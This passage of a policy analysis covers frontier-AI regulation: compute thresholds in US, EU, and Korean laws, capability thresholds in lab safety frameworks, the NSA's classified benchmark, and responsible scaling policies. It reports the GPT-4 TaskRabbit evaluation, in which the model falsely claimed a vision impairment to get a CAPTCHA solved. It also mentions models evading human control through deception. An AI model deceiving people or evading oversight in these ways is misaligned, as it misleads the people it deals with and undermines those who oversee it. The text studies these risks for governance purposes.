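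SB 53 has a $500 million revenue test instead of the cost test. The revenue test decides whether a developer counts as "large" and has the heavier duties. A start-up that raised billions from investors but sold little would not be large, however capable its model was. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, and Illinois's SB 315 use the same compute and revenue figures, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

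### The European and South Korean tests

The EU AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25. Under Article 51, a model above the threshold is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", the Act's test for systemic risk. A provider can try to rebut the presumption under Article 52, as adopted in 2024, by arguing that its model's specific characteristics mean it exceptionally does not pose systemic risks. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, after considering factors such as its benchmark performance and number of users. It can amend the threshold as the technology changes.

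The Act's drafters seem to have borrowed from the American order, though they set a different compute threshold. The order came first, and both texts define a floating-point operation in almost the same words, including the description of how computers store floating-point numbers.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, leaves the training-compute threshold to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10^26 operations. The government can therefore change the threshold without new legislation.

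| Text | Training compute | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Above 10^26 (10^23 for mainly biological data) | Interim test, until the Commerce Department replaced it |
| SB 1047, May 2024 version | Above 10^26 | Or performance equal to a 10^26 model of 2024 |
| SB 1047, final version, vetoed | Above 10^26 | And a training cost above $100 million; separate test for fine-tuned models |
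| EU AI Act, 2024 | Above 10^25 | Provider can rebut; Commission can add models below the line |
| SB 53, RAISE Act as amended, SB 315 | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for "large" developers |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26 | Figure set by decree |

### Calculating a model's compute

Anyone who knows a language model's size and the amount of text it learned from can estimate its training compute:

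compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, the calculation includes only those.

For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the formula gives 3.15 × 10^23. Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* gives 3.14 × 10^23, about 1/318 of the American threshold.

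Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

The model's training compute is almost four times the EU threshold and less than two-fifths of the American one. Under the EU Act, Meta would have to accept the systemic-risk classification or argue against it. Under SB 53, the model would count as a frontier model only if Meta had trained it on about 41 trillion tokens.

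When legislators were writing these rules, the two thresholds separated existing products. *Data-Centric AI Governance* lists training compute estimates of 2.2 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4 and 5.0 × 10^25 for Google's Gemini 1.5, both between the thresholds. Anthropic's Claude 2, at 3.9 × 10^24, was below both.

### Capable models below the line

A lab can make a capable model without much training compute through distillation, which means training a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". A student with 30 billion parameters that learns from 15 trillion tokens needs 2.7 × 10^24 operations for its own training. That is well below both thresholds, although the student may have acquired many of the abilities of a teacher that was above them.

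Whether the teacher model's compute counts depends on the law. California's SB 53 does not mention distillation, and a student trained from scratch does not appear to be a modified version of "a preceding foundation model". On the most natural reading, the student is therefore not a frontier model, and the law would encourage, but not require, its developer to report a serious incident involving it. By contrast, New York's RAISE Act, as passed by the legislature in 2025, expressly covered models distilled from frontier models if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

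Under the EU Act's recitals, the explanatory notes at its start, training compute includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data. If a teacher model with a trillion parameters generated all 15 trillion of a student model's training tokens, at two operations per parameter per token, it would add 3 × 10^25 operations. That would put the student above the EU threshold, while a student trained mostly on ordinary text would stay below it.

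Labs and users can also raise a model's performance after training, by letting it reason at length or by generating many answers and keeping the best. Generating a thousand answers with the Llama model would take a thousand times the computation of a single answer, but its training compute would still be 3.8 × 10^25 operations. SB 53 counts the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason, but not the reasoning it later does for users.

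*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that adding computation at the time of use could make training-compute thresholds ineffective, because a model below a threshold could come to perform like one above it. The paper adds that the gains level off, so a model of GPT-4's ability might make little use of 100,000 times more computation. If the legal test also counted computation at the time of use, the result would depend on what each user did with the model, which its developer cannot know beforehand. Executive Order 14409 avoids this problem by basing its test on a model's cyber capabilities instead of its training compute.

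### How many models pass

No publicly available model met California's proposed threshold in September 2024, according to the Associated Press report *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* (KSL, 2024). By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above the EU's threshold.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median forecasts, made in April 2025, that 165 models will have passed 10^25 by the end of 2028 and 81 will have passed 10^26. It also projects that the number of new models above each threshold will rise every year, which could overload regulators and burden more and more developers. In the three states, the revenue test limits that burden by giving smaller companies only the lighter duties.

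### Hooker's criticism and the "first filter"

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, published the best-known criticism of these thresholds in July 2024. She argued that the link between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and that the thresholds governments had written were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Labs were getting better performance from less compute, which a fixed threshold would not account for. Hooker was also listed as an author on the Anderljung paper, although this did not imply agreement with every claim in it.

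The main defense of compute thresholds had appeared two months earlier, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024). Heim and Koessler treat compute as a first filter for models that might be dangerous, with capability tests then determining what safeguards those models need. They call the debate over which kind of threshold is better "misguided", since each serves a different purpose. They also accept that compute thresholds are insufficient alone and need updating, and they think "effective compute", which adjusts for improvements in algorithms, is a promising alternative.

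Critics of SB 1047 doubted that the filter was harmless. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if 10^26 operations was "the size of the model you need to, like, cure cancer". This objection is strongest against a law that would stop or delay a model. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that registering or reporting a model puts little burden on its developer, and that compute and cost may be the only workable tests until governments can evaluate models well themselves.

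Legislators have mostly sided with Heim and Koessler. All three state laws came after Hooker's paper and use the number she criticized. Her technical argument has held up better than her policy advice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still cites her argument and lists distillation and computation done when a model is used among the main weaknesses of compute thresholds.

The answer to Hooker also works better for some laws than for others. A first filter can safely flag some harmless models, because later tests will clear them, but missing dangerous ones is much less safe, since nobody is then required to test them. Under the EU Act, the Commission can add a model that the filter missed, whereas the state laws offer no remedy short of new legislation. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may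 pose catastrophic risks in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) had warned the governor's working group that California's laws would probably lack a way to update their thresholds unless someone pressed for one. SB 53 provides only a weak way to update them, through yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology.

Supporters of thresholds disagree about whether the number should rise or fall over time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says that 10^26 is intended to rise, so that the rules still affect only a few leading systems. Anderljung and colleagues suggested a threshold that would fall by formula, much as some dollar amounts in US law are adjusted for inflation, because a given ability takes less compute each year. The choice depends on whether a law is meant to cover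 the most advanced models, which suits a rising threshold, or dangerous models, which suits a falling one. SB 53 directs the department to keep the definition on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which points towards raising the threshold. The department could then recommend removing models from the law even though they are as dangerous as when it first covered them.

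## "Dangerous capabilities" and the thresholds built on them

A compute threshold identifies models that might be dangerous, but testing is needed to find out what those models can do. Labs began such tests before any law required them. Before GPT-4's release in March 2023, OpenAI let ARC Evals (later METR) test whether the model could gain resources and copy itself without human help. In one test, the team used GPT-4 to message a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, and ask for help solving a CAPTCHA. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment. In preliminary experiments, ARC Evals nevertheless found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating by itself.

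The people doing this work already used the phrase "dangerous capabilities". In February 2023, Jade Leung of OpenAI and two others organized a workshop on testing for such capabilities, according to the acknowledgments in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., May 2023). Most of that paper's authors worked at labs, and one came from the nonprofit that ran ARC Evals. The Anderljung paper, published two months later, had mostly authors from outside the labs. "Dangerous capabilities" is therefore more plausibly a lab term than "frontier model" is.

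Shevlane and colleagues list nine dangerous capabilities, from cyberattacks to "self-proliferation", the ability that ARC Evals had tested. They leave out harm that depends mainly on how AI interacts with the economy and society, because testing a model reveals little about it. They also leave out harm from models that do important jobs badly, which they think existing tests of accuracy and robustness could address.

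### Capability and risk

A capability is something a model can do. The risk it poses also depends on who uses the model, what they want, what safeguards they face and how well prepared everyone else is. A model that can teach a beginner to make a nerve agent has the same capability wherever it runs, but it poses little risk on an isolated computer in a secure laboratory and much more if its developer lets anyone download it.

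According to Shevlane and colleagues, a capability can cause harm if a person misuses it or if the model has a propensity to apply it harmfully without being asked. Developers therefore need to test for both capability and propensity. Since nobody can be sure of a model's propensities, they propose treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming it is misused or does not behave as intended.

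A capability threshold likewise marks a level of ability at which a developer should add safeguards, however likely it is that someone will misuse the model. A risk threshold, by contrast, marks how much danger people are willing to accept. For example, Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death per 10,000 people per year. Checking a power station against that limit requires estimating how often accidents will happen and how many people they will kill. A capability threshold requires neither estimate, so it is easier to apply to a new technology but less informative about how safe people are.

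Even the capability can be hard to measure. GPT-3 had been available for many months before researchers showed that asking it to reason step by step greatly improved its performance. It is therefore easier to show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one.

### How the labs write their thresholds

Anthropic's original AI Safety Levels (ASLs), like biosafety levels, required stronger safeguards as the danger grew. A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed a model to keep the ASL-2 safeguards if it was far enough below the capability thresholds, and required the ASL-3 safeguards once it had passed a threshold.

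Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, keeps the ASL-3 protections but no longer bases its industry recommendations on the levels. It instead recommends that developers provide a "strong argument" that their models will not make catastrophe significantly more likely. It has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The higher one covers new weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. A model crosses it if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

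OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels, "High" and "Critical". The framework requires OpenAI to sufficiently minimize the associated risks before it releases a model that reaches High. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats.

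Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a severe risk without additional safeguards. Under its September 2025 framework, a model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to increase expected harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that most need strict governance. In April 2026 it added lower "tracked capability levels" in some domains, which are now part of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

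| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lower (2026) | People with a basic technical background | Existing kinds of chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential |
| Anthropic, higher (2026) | A well-resourced team | New weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19 |
| OpenAI, High (2025) | Novices with some relevant training | Known biological or chemical threats |
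| Google DeepMind, CBRN level (2025) | People with low to medium resources | Severe additional harm from CBRN weapons |

Anthropic's lower threshold and OpenAI's High threshold are similar. Both concern amateurs and known weapons, and a model that clearly crossed one would probably cross the other. Google DeepMind's wording is closer to a risk threshold, because expected harm depends on both what the model can do and how likely people are to use its help. None of the three companies quantifies its key word ("significantly", "meaningful" or "severe").

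The baseline matters as much as the adjective. If a lab compares each new model with what people can already get, including last year's models, every new model may seem to add only a little. OpenAI avoids this by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021. For its higher threshold, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Against a fixed baseline, a series of small improvements can add up until a model crosses the threshold.

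These thresholds can change what a lab does. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. One way for a model to reach that level is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". Without waiting for proof that Astra had done so, OpenAI tightened security, monitored all uses of the model as an agent and paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements.

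The lab that wrote the threshold still decided when the model might have reached it. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet say in much detail which tests will show whether a model has reached a threshold, and that one developer's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

Labs can also stop tracking a capability. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion, which is on the Shevlane list, but its 2025 framework does not. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz found that argument "entirely unpersuasive".

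### The three capabilities in the Biden order

Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), included the idea of dangerous capabilities in its definition of a "dual-use foundation model" without using the phrase. The definition gave three examples of seriously risky tasks, which the table compares with the Shevlane list, published five months earlier.

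| Shevlane and colleagues, May 2023 | Executive Order 14110, October 2023 |
|---|---|
| Weapons acquisition | Reworded: lowering the barrier for non-experts to CBRN weapons |
| Cyber-offense | Kept, with a focus on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities automatically |
| Deception | Kept only as a means of evading human control |
| Self-proliferation | Not named, but overlaps with evading human control |
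| Situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and of whether it is being tested) | Not named |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Not named |
| Political strategy | Not named |
| Long-horizon planning | Not named |
| AI development | Not named |

The order is narrower than the list in some ways. Shevlane and colleagues did not limit weapons to CBRN weapons, and they counted a model's ability to insert subtle bugs into software while working as a coding assistant. They were also interested in planning and AI development partly because these abilities could make other dangers worse, whereas the order names tasks closer to the harm itself.

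The Anderljung paper is a closer match. It gives four examples of what future models might do: help a non-expert design and make new biological or chemical weapons, spread highly persuasive disinformation, carry out unprecedented cyberattacks, and evade human control through deception and obfuscation. The order gives three of these in the same sequence, omitting only disinformation. The wording of the last example is also nearly identical, and it is unusual enough that two groups of writers would be unlikely to arrive at it separately. The order's drafters probably worked from the paper or from a text related to it.

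The definition could still have covered persuasion, which was not among its three examples. The words "such as by" introduce those examples, so a model that was extremely good at political manipulation could in principle have met the definition if that ability posed a serious risk to national security. In practice, a company checking its models against the definition would have started with the dangers listed in it.

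### Laws that require thresholds without setting them

*California SB 53* (2025) requires each large developer to publish a framework describing how it approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. These "may include multiple-tiered thresholds", but the statute does not define its own version of High or Critical, and it does not specify how many thresholds a company needs or how capable a model must be to reach one.

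Once a developer has set its thresholds, California's statute requires it to comply with its own framework and bars it from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. The developer can still raise a threshold that has become inconvenient, provided that it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days. The statute does not require any agency to approve the justification.

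The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is somewhat stricter. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to define measurable "risk tiers" for each systemic risk they identify. They must define the tiers in terms of capabilities, though they may add other measures, and at least one tier must be above the level the model has already reached. Companies still choose the levels, but they must give their frameworks to the AI Office, so a regulator sees them.

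There is a good argument for leaving the levels open. Legislators in 2025 would have found it difficult to describe the cyber abilities that worried OpenAI in August 2026, and a threshold fixed in a statute could quickly have become obsolete. But open levels also allow two companies to obey the same law while applying different standards to the same danger.

The labs have meanwhile begun to separate their own terms from the legal ones. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning", and the company deals with SB 53's definition in a separate compliance document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices fit the Californian law and the European code. It states that the older *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on legal compute thresholds. A lab's internal threshold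 may therefore differ from the one it reports to a government.

### A threshold set by the National Security Agency

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 has the government, rather than the labs, choose the threshold. According to the text on the White House website, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) must consult other officials before determining what makes a model a "covered frontier model". The classified benchmark used for that decision covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could design a new pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

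Labs can choose whether to give the government early access to a covered model, but not whether a model is labeled as covered. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest", as Breaking Defense (2026) reported. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that developers may not know in advance whether a model will qualify, and that the public will have no chance to comment on the criteria. The order partly addresses the lack of advance notice by letting a developer ask the government about a model still under development, though the developer might not learn the criteria behind the answer.

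Shevlane and colleagues had also given a technical justification for secrecy three years earlier. If developers can see a test, they can train models to pass it, deliberately or by accident, and the result is then weak evidence about the danger. Attackers can also learn what to try from test materials. These are good reasons to keep the questions secret, but much weaker reasons to keep secret the rules about which models are tested and what happens if they fail. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* proposes keeping the tests classified and adding a public screen, based on compute or capability, so that developers know whether the government will review them.

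A separate objection is that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside the agency to catch mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises this problem and recommends using federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. Civilian testing might have provided another check, but in June the *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office cited reports that the government had told its civilian testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

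The public record of how the government has used the order is thin:

- **3 August 2026:** The White House had met its 1 August deadline for the voluntary framework but would not disclose its contents or when companies would use it, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*.
- **August:** The White House told major developers that the program would not include open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reported.
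- **27 August:** Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said that the agency wanted "access to all the models". Kosiba did not name the companies involved or confirm that any had handed over an unreleased model.
- **3 September:** Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported a lawsuit against federal agencies over the secrecy.
- **10 September:** The framework was still not public, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).
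- **13 October:** It remained unpublished, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed the models it covers among the things still unknown.

Because open-weight models are excluded, a model's cyber capability does not by itself decide whether the government tests it, although capability is the only criterion in the order's definition. The government may have reasoned that a 30-day head start is of little use for a model that everyone will soon be able to download, but such a model is also the hardest to withdraw if it turns out to be dangerous.

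The government made its strongest known interventions without relying on the new definition. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline. Two weeks later, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to customers the administration had approved. Officials had not yet finished the framework at the time (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). The government later lifted the controls, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 publicly in July.

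The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps amount to licensing, even though the order disclaims it. The center is a frequent critic of the president, but the two episodes show officials deciding who could use new models. They are weaker evidence about the NSA's threshold, which had no visible part in either. The article also says that covered frontier models are "best described" as those that match or exceed today's most advanced models. This nearly repeats the UK's definition for its 2023 summit, and it does not mention cyber capabilities. Because the actual test is classified, the article uses the older public meaning of "frontier".

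### The objection from safety engineering

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, object to the whole approach. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025), they accuse labs and AI safety organizations of "safety revisionism", by which they mean replacing the established methods of safety engineering with vaguer ones under similar names. Khlaaf and West are mainly concerned with military systems and critical infrastructure.

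In the older method, a society first decides how much risk it will tolerate, usually through elected representatives and regulators. Engineers turn that decision into a threshold for a particular system in a particular setting. They then write a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system meets the threshold. The thresholds can be precise. For example, a protective device at "safety integrity level 2" fails between once in 100 and once in 1,000 times it is needed. If a factory would otherwise have an explosion every ten years, a shutdown system at that level would reduce the rate to one every 1,000 to 10,000 years.

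Khlaaf and West find nothing comparable in the labs' frameworks. A promise that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" includes no number and no definition of the catastrophe. They also criticize Google DeepMind for saying that a safety case produces a target, when its purpose is to show that a system meets a target set by somebody else. In their view, this lets the companies building the technology decide how many deaths are acceptable.

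The wording of the 2026 thresholds supports their complaint about precision. Anthropic's policy also somewhat supports their fear that an arms race would weaken safety standards. The company had previously committed to reducing the risks of its own models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. It now says it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations if others don't, because a developer that paused might let less careful ones set the pace.

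It is harder to show that the new vocabulary displaced stricter thresholds. Khlaaf and West themselves say that governments have never agreed on risk thresholds for AI, so the labs had no existing limit on general-purpose models to remove. Their best example is Task Force Lima, a US Defense Department group that was supposed to work out how to evaluate foundation models for military use. They say it adopted capability evaluations instead of traditional safety methods, which is evidence that at least one department used the new approach where it could have used the old one.

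The best reply to Khlaaf and West comes from Shevlane and colleagues, who wrote two years earlier. Traditional safety analysis begins with a specific use, but a model with dangerous capabilities can cause harm even when its developer offers it for harmless uses. An engineer could show that a chatbot answers customers' questions reliably without learning whether it can help someone attack a power grid. Failure rates for deliberate misuse are also hard to calculate because attackers change their methods when a defense works.

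Khlaaf and West answer that misuse is an old problem, seen in nuclear proliferation and cybercrime, and they call many of the feared capabilities speculative. The second point no longer holds up well for cyberattacks, given what OpenAI found in Astra. But that finding only justifies adding capability thresholds to ordinary safety engineering, not replacing it. Shevlane and colleagues explicitly left incompetent performance to other tests, so a military buyer cannot use a dangerous-capability evaluation to show that a model will identify targets reliably.

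The reply also leaves open who should decide how much risk is acceptable, and on this Anthropic partly agrees with its critics. Its policy says its recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. SB 53 gives no one the power to decide whether such arguments are adequate.

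## "Responsible scaling" and the safety frameworks that laws now require

The documents in which labs set their own thresholds began as conditional promises. Anthropic published its first *Responsible Scaling Policy* on 19 September 2023. "Scaling" here means training larger models with more compute. The same month, ARC Evals, which had helped develop the idea, wrote that such a policy should state how capable a model the lab could handle safely with its current protections, and what evidence would make it too dangerous to continue until those protections improved.

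A policy of this kind combines capability thresholds, tests that show when a model is near one, safeguards to match each threshold, and a promise to stop if the safeguards are not ready in time. Anthropic's 2023 policy required the company to test a model in training after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months. If a test showed that the model needed ASL-3 safeguards and the company had only the ASL-2 ones, Anthropic had to pause until the ASL-3 safeguards were ready. Without that promise, the policy would have allowed the company to continue after learning that a model was dangerous.

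### The argument over the name

Siméon Campos, who runs the French nonprofit SaferAI, objected to both the name and the method of these policies in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (October 2023). He argued that the name presumes scaling is responsible, which a lab should have to demonstrate. He also complained that the policies left out basic steps of risk management, such as deciding how much risk is tolerable and estimating how likely each kind of harm is. Khlaaf and West made a similar complaint two years later.

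Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had set out the main defense earlier that month in a post titled *RSPs are pauses done right*. He argued that people who called for an immediate pause in AI development rarely said what would end it and had little chance of getting one. A responsible scaling policy specifies what would trigger a pause and what a lab must do before it can resume, and governments could later make those conditions law. Paul Christiano, who founded the organization that ARC Evals belonged to, supported the policies but thought them no substitute for regulation. He believed that if the world were united on reducing the risk, a long, enforced global pause would be better.

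Hubinger's defense answers Campos only if the promise to stop is real. If a lab keeps the thresholds and tests but drops the promise, it has only a testing program, and Campos is right about what the term "responsible scaling" assumes.

### From "responsible scaling" to "safety framework"

Within weeks, the UK government adopted a version of the phrase, "responsible capability scaling", in *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, which it published on 27 October 2023 ahead of the Bletchley summit. The document recommended that companies set risk thresholds in advance, agree on safeguards for each, and prepare to pause if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were in place.

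Other labs wrote similar documents under different titles. OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023, Google DeepMind its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024, and Meta its *Frontier AI Framework* in February 2025. Competitors probably did not want to name their policies after Anthropic's. METR itself came to use "frontier AI safety policies" as the general term.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including the leading American labs and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish a "safety framework" before the February 2025 summit in Paris and to identify the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They also promised, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This commitment to stop is explicit, although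 each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether a model has reached them.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 calls the document a "Safety and Security Framework". Companies that sign the relevant chapter agree to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, they must act before proceeding, for example by restricting the model or withdrawing it from the market.

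SB 53 requires large developers to have a "frontier AI framework", a phrase Meta had used as a title seven months earlier. The framework must describe how they set thresholds, test models and apply safeguards, and how they review those safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. In the text that AGORA reproduces, the framework provisions do not require developers to stop if the review finds the safeguards inadequate.

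| Text | Thresholds | Tests | Matching safeguards | Promise to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, September 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| UK *Emerging Processes*, October 2023 | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommends preparing to pause |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, "in the extreme" |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for companies that sign |
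| SB 53, RAISE Act as amended, SB 315 | Company sets and describes them | Company describes them | Company describes them | No |
| Anthropic's policy, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Partly; some are recommendations to the whole industry | No general promise |

State legislators had already written a duty to stop into two bills. California's SB 1047 would have barred a developer from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a similar ban for large developers, but the state removed it when it replaced much of the act with language from California law.

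*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes signs of an emerging consensus on regulating frontier models through published safety frameworks. The consensus covers publishing a framework and most of its contents, but not the promise to stop. None of the three states requires that promise, and in Europe it applies only to companies that choose to sign the code.

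### How a company's own document becomes binding

Under SB 53, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. The statute lists ten topics for the framework, including cybersecurity, outside assessment and the risks of using a model internally, but leaves most of the substance to the company. A developer that fails to comply with its own framework violates the law, and the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

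American regulators have long treated privacy policies in much the same way. No general federal statute specifies what a company's privacy policy must promise, but the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks those promises, because that deceives customers. SB 53 goes further by making the safety framework itself compulsory.

Suppose a company's framework says it will not release a model that can help amateurs make a biological weapon until outside experts have tried and failed to get around the safeguards. SB 53 does not require such a test, but once the company has published that commitment, releasing the model without the test could bring a penalty of up to $1 million. A competitor whose framework promises only "appropriate testing" could release an equally dangerous model after a much weaker test without penalty.

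The device therefore gives a careful company a reason to promise less. A promise to stop is the riskiest to publish, because keeping it could make a company lose its place in the market and breaking it is now illegal. The penalty alone doesn't fully explain this incentive, since $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest company that counts as large. A finding by the attorney general that a lab had broken its safety promises would also hurt the lab's reputation and give its opponents in court something to cite.

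A serious case for the approach rests on what *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls an "evidence dilemma". Legislators may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 relies on companies, which have much of the expertise, to design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check the companies' claims. Legislators can then use what they learn to write better rules.

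California can check only some of these claims. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They can redact trade secrets and security details but must keep the full version for five years. These provisions don't require anyone outside the company to check whether it followed its framework, so the state relies heavily on incident reports and whistleblowers.

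New York takes the same approach, but sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with California's 15 days, and creates an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services. Companies that sign the EU code generally need to publish only a summary of the framework they give the AI Office, and only if publishing it helps to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### When a company rewrites its framework

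SB 53 treats breaking a safety framework very differently from changing it. If a lab's framework requires a safeguard that the lab has not finished, releasing the model anyway is a violation. But if the lab removes the requirement on 1 March and releases the model on 2 March, it has until 31 March to publish the new framework and a justification. On a literal reading, the public could learn of the change four weeks after the release. The attorney general could argue that the published framework binds the lab until it publishes a new one, but the statute doesn't say so.

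Labs were already revising their policies close to important releases before SB 53 existed. In May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's own policy allowed this change. The company may have had good technical reasons for it, but under a fixed standard it would have had to meet the old requirement or delay the model.

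In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. TIME reported that the company would now consider delaying development only if it believed both that it led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told the magazine that stopping would not help anyone if competitors kept going. The revised policy also added regular public risk reports, with outside review in some cases.

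Kaplan's reasoning is not obviously wrong, but competition already existed in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise and Hubinger defended it as a pause with conditions. Campos had warned that these policies let companies promise more than they would deliver, and he was right about the central promise.

There is little evidence that SB 53 encouraged Anthropic to promise less in this revision of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, although the law took effect on 1 January 2026, less than two months earlier. Anthropic gave competition as its reason for the change, and it already had a separate document for complying with SB 53. If that document is its only "frontier AI framework" under the law, the law would not have required Anthropic to justify changing the policy.

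OpenAI's two documents raise the same problem. OpenAI applied the Critical level of its *Preparedness Framework* to Astra in August 2026. But if only its *Frontier Governance Framework* counts as the legal framework, ignoring the *Preparedness Framework*'s High and Critical levels would be a violation only to the extent that the *Frontier Governance Framework* incorporates them.

A regulator could argue that SB 53 covers both of OpenAI's documents and both of Anthropic's, because its definition of a frontier AI framework is broad enough to fit them all. A regulator could also rely on the statute's ban on materially misleading statements, which covers what a developer says about managing catastrophic risk in any document. A lab that told the public it was following a voluntary policy while ignoring it could break that rule, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

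A company can also avoid having to revise its framework by writing flexibility into it. Since April 2025, the *Preparedness Framework* has allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and would acknowledge the change publicly. If the framework required by law contains such a clause, a company can lower its safeguards in response to a rival and still comply with it.

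### Legal endogeneity

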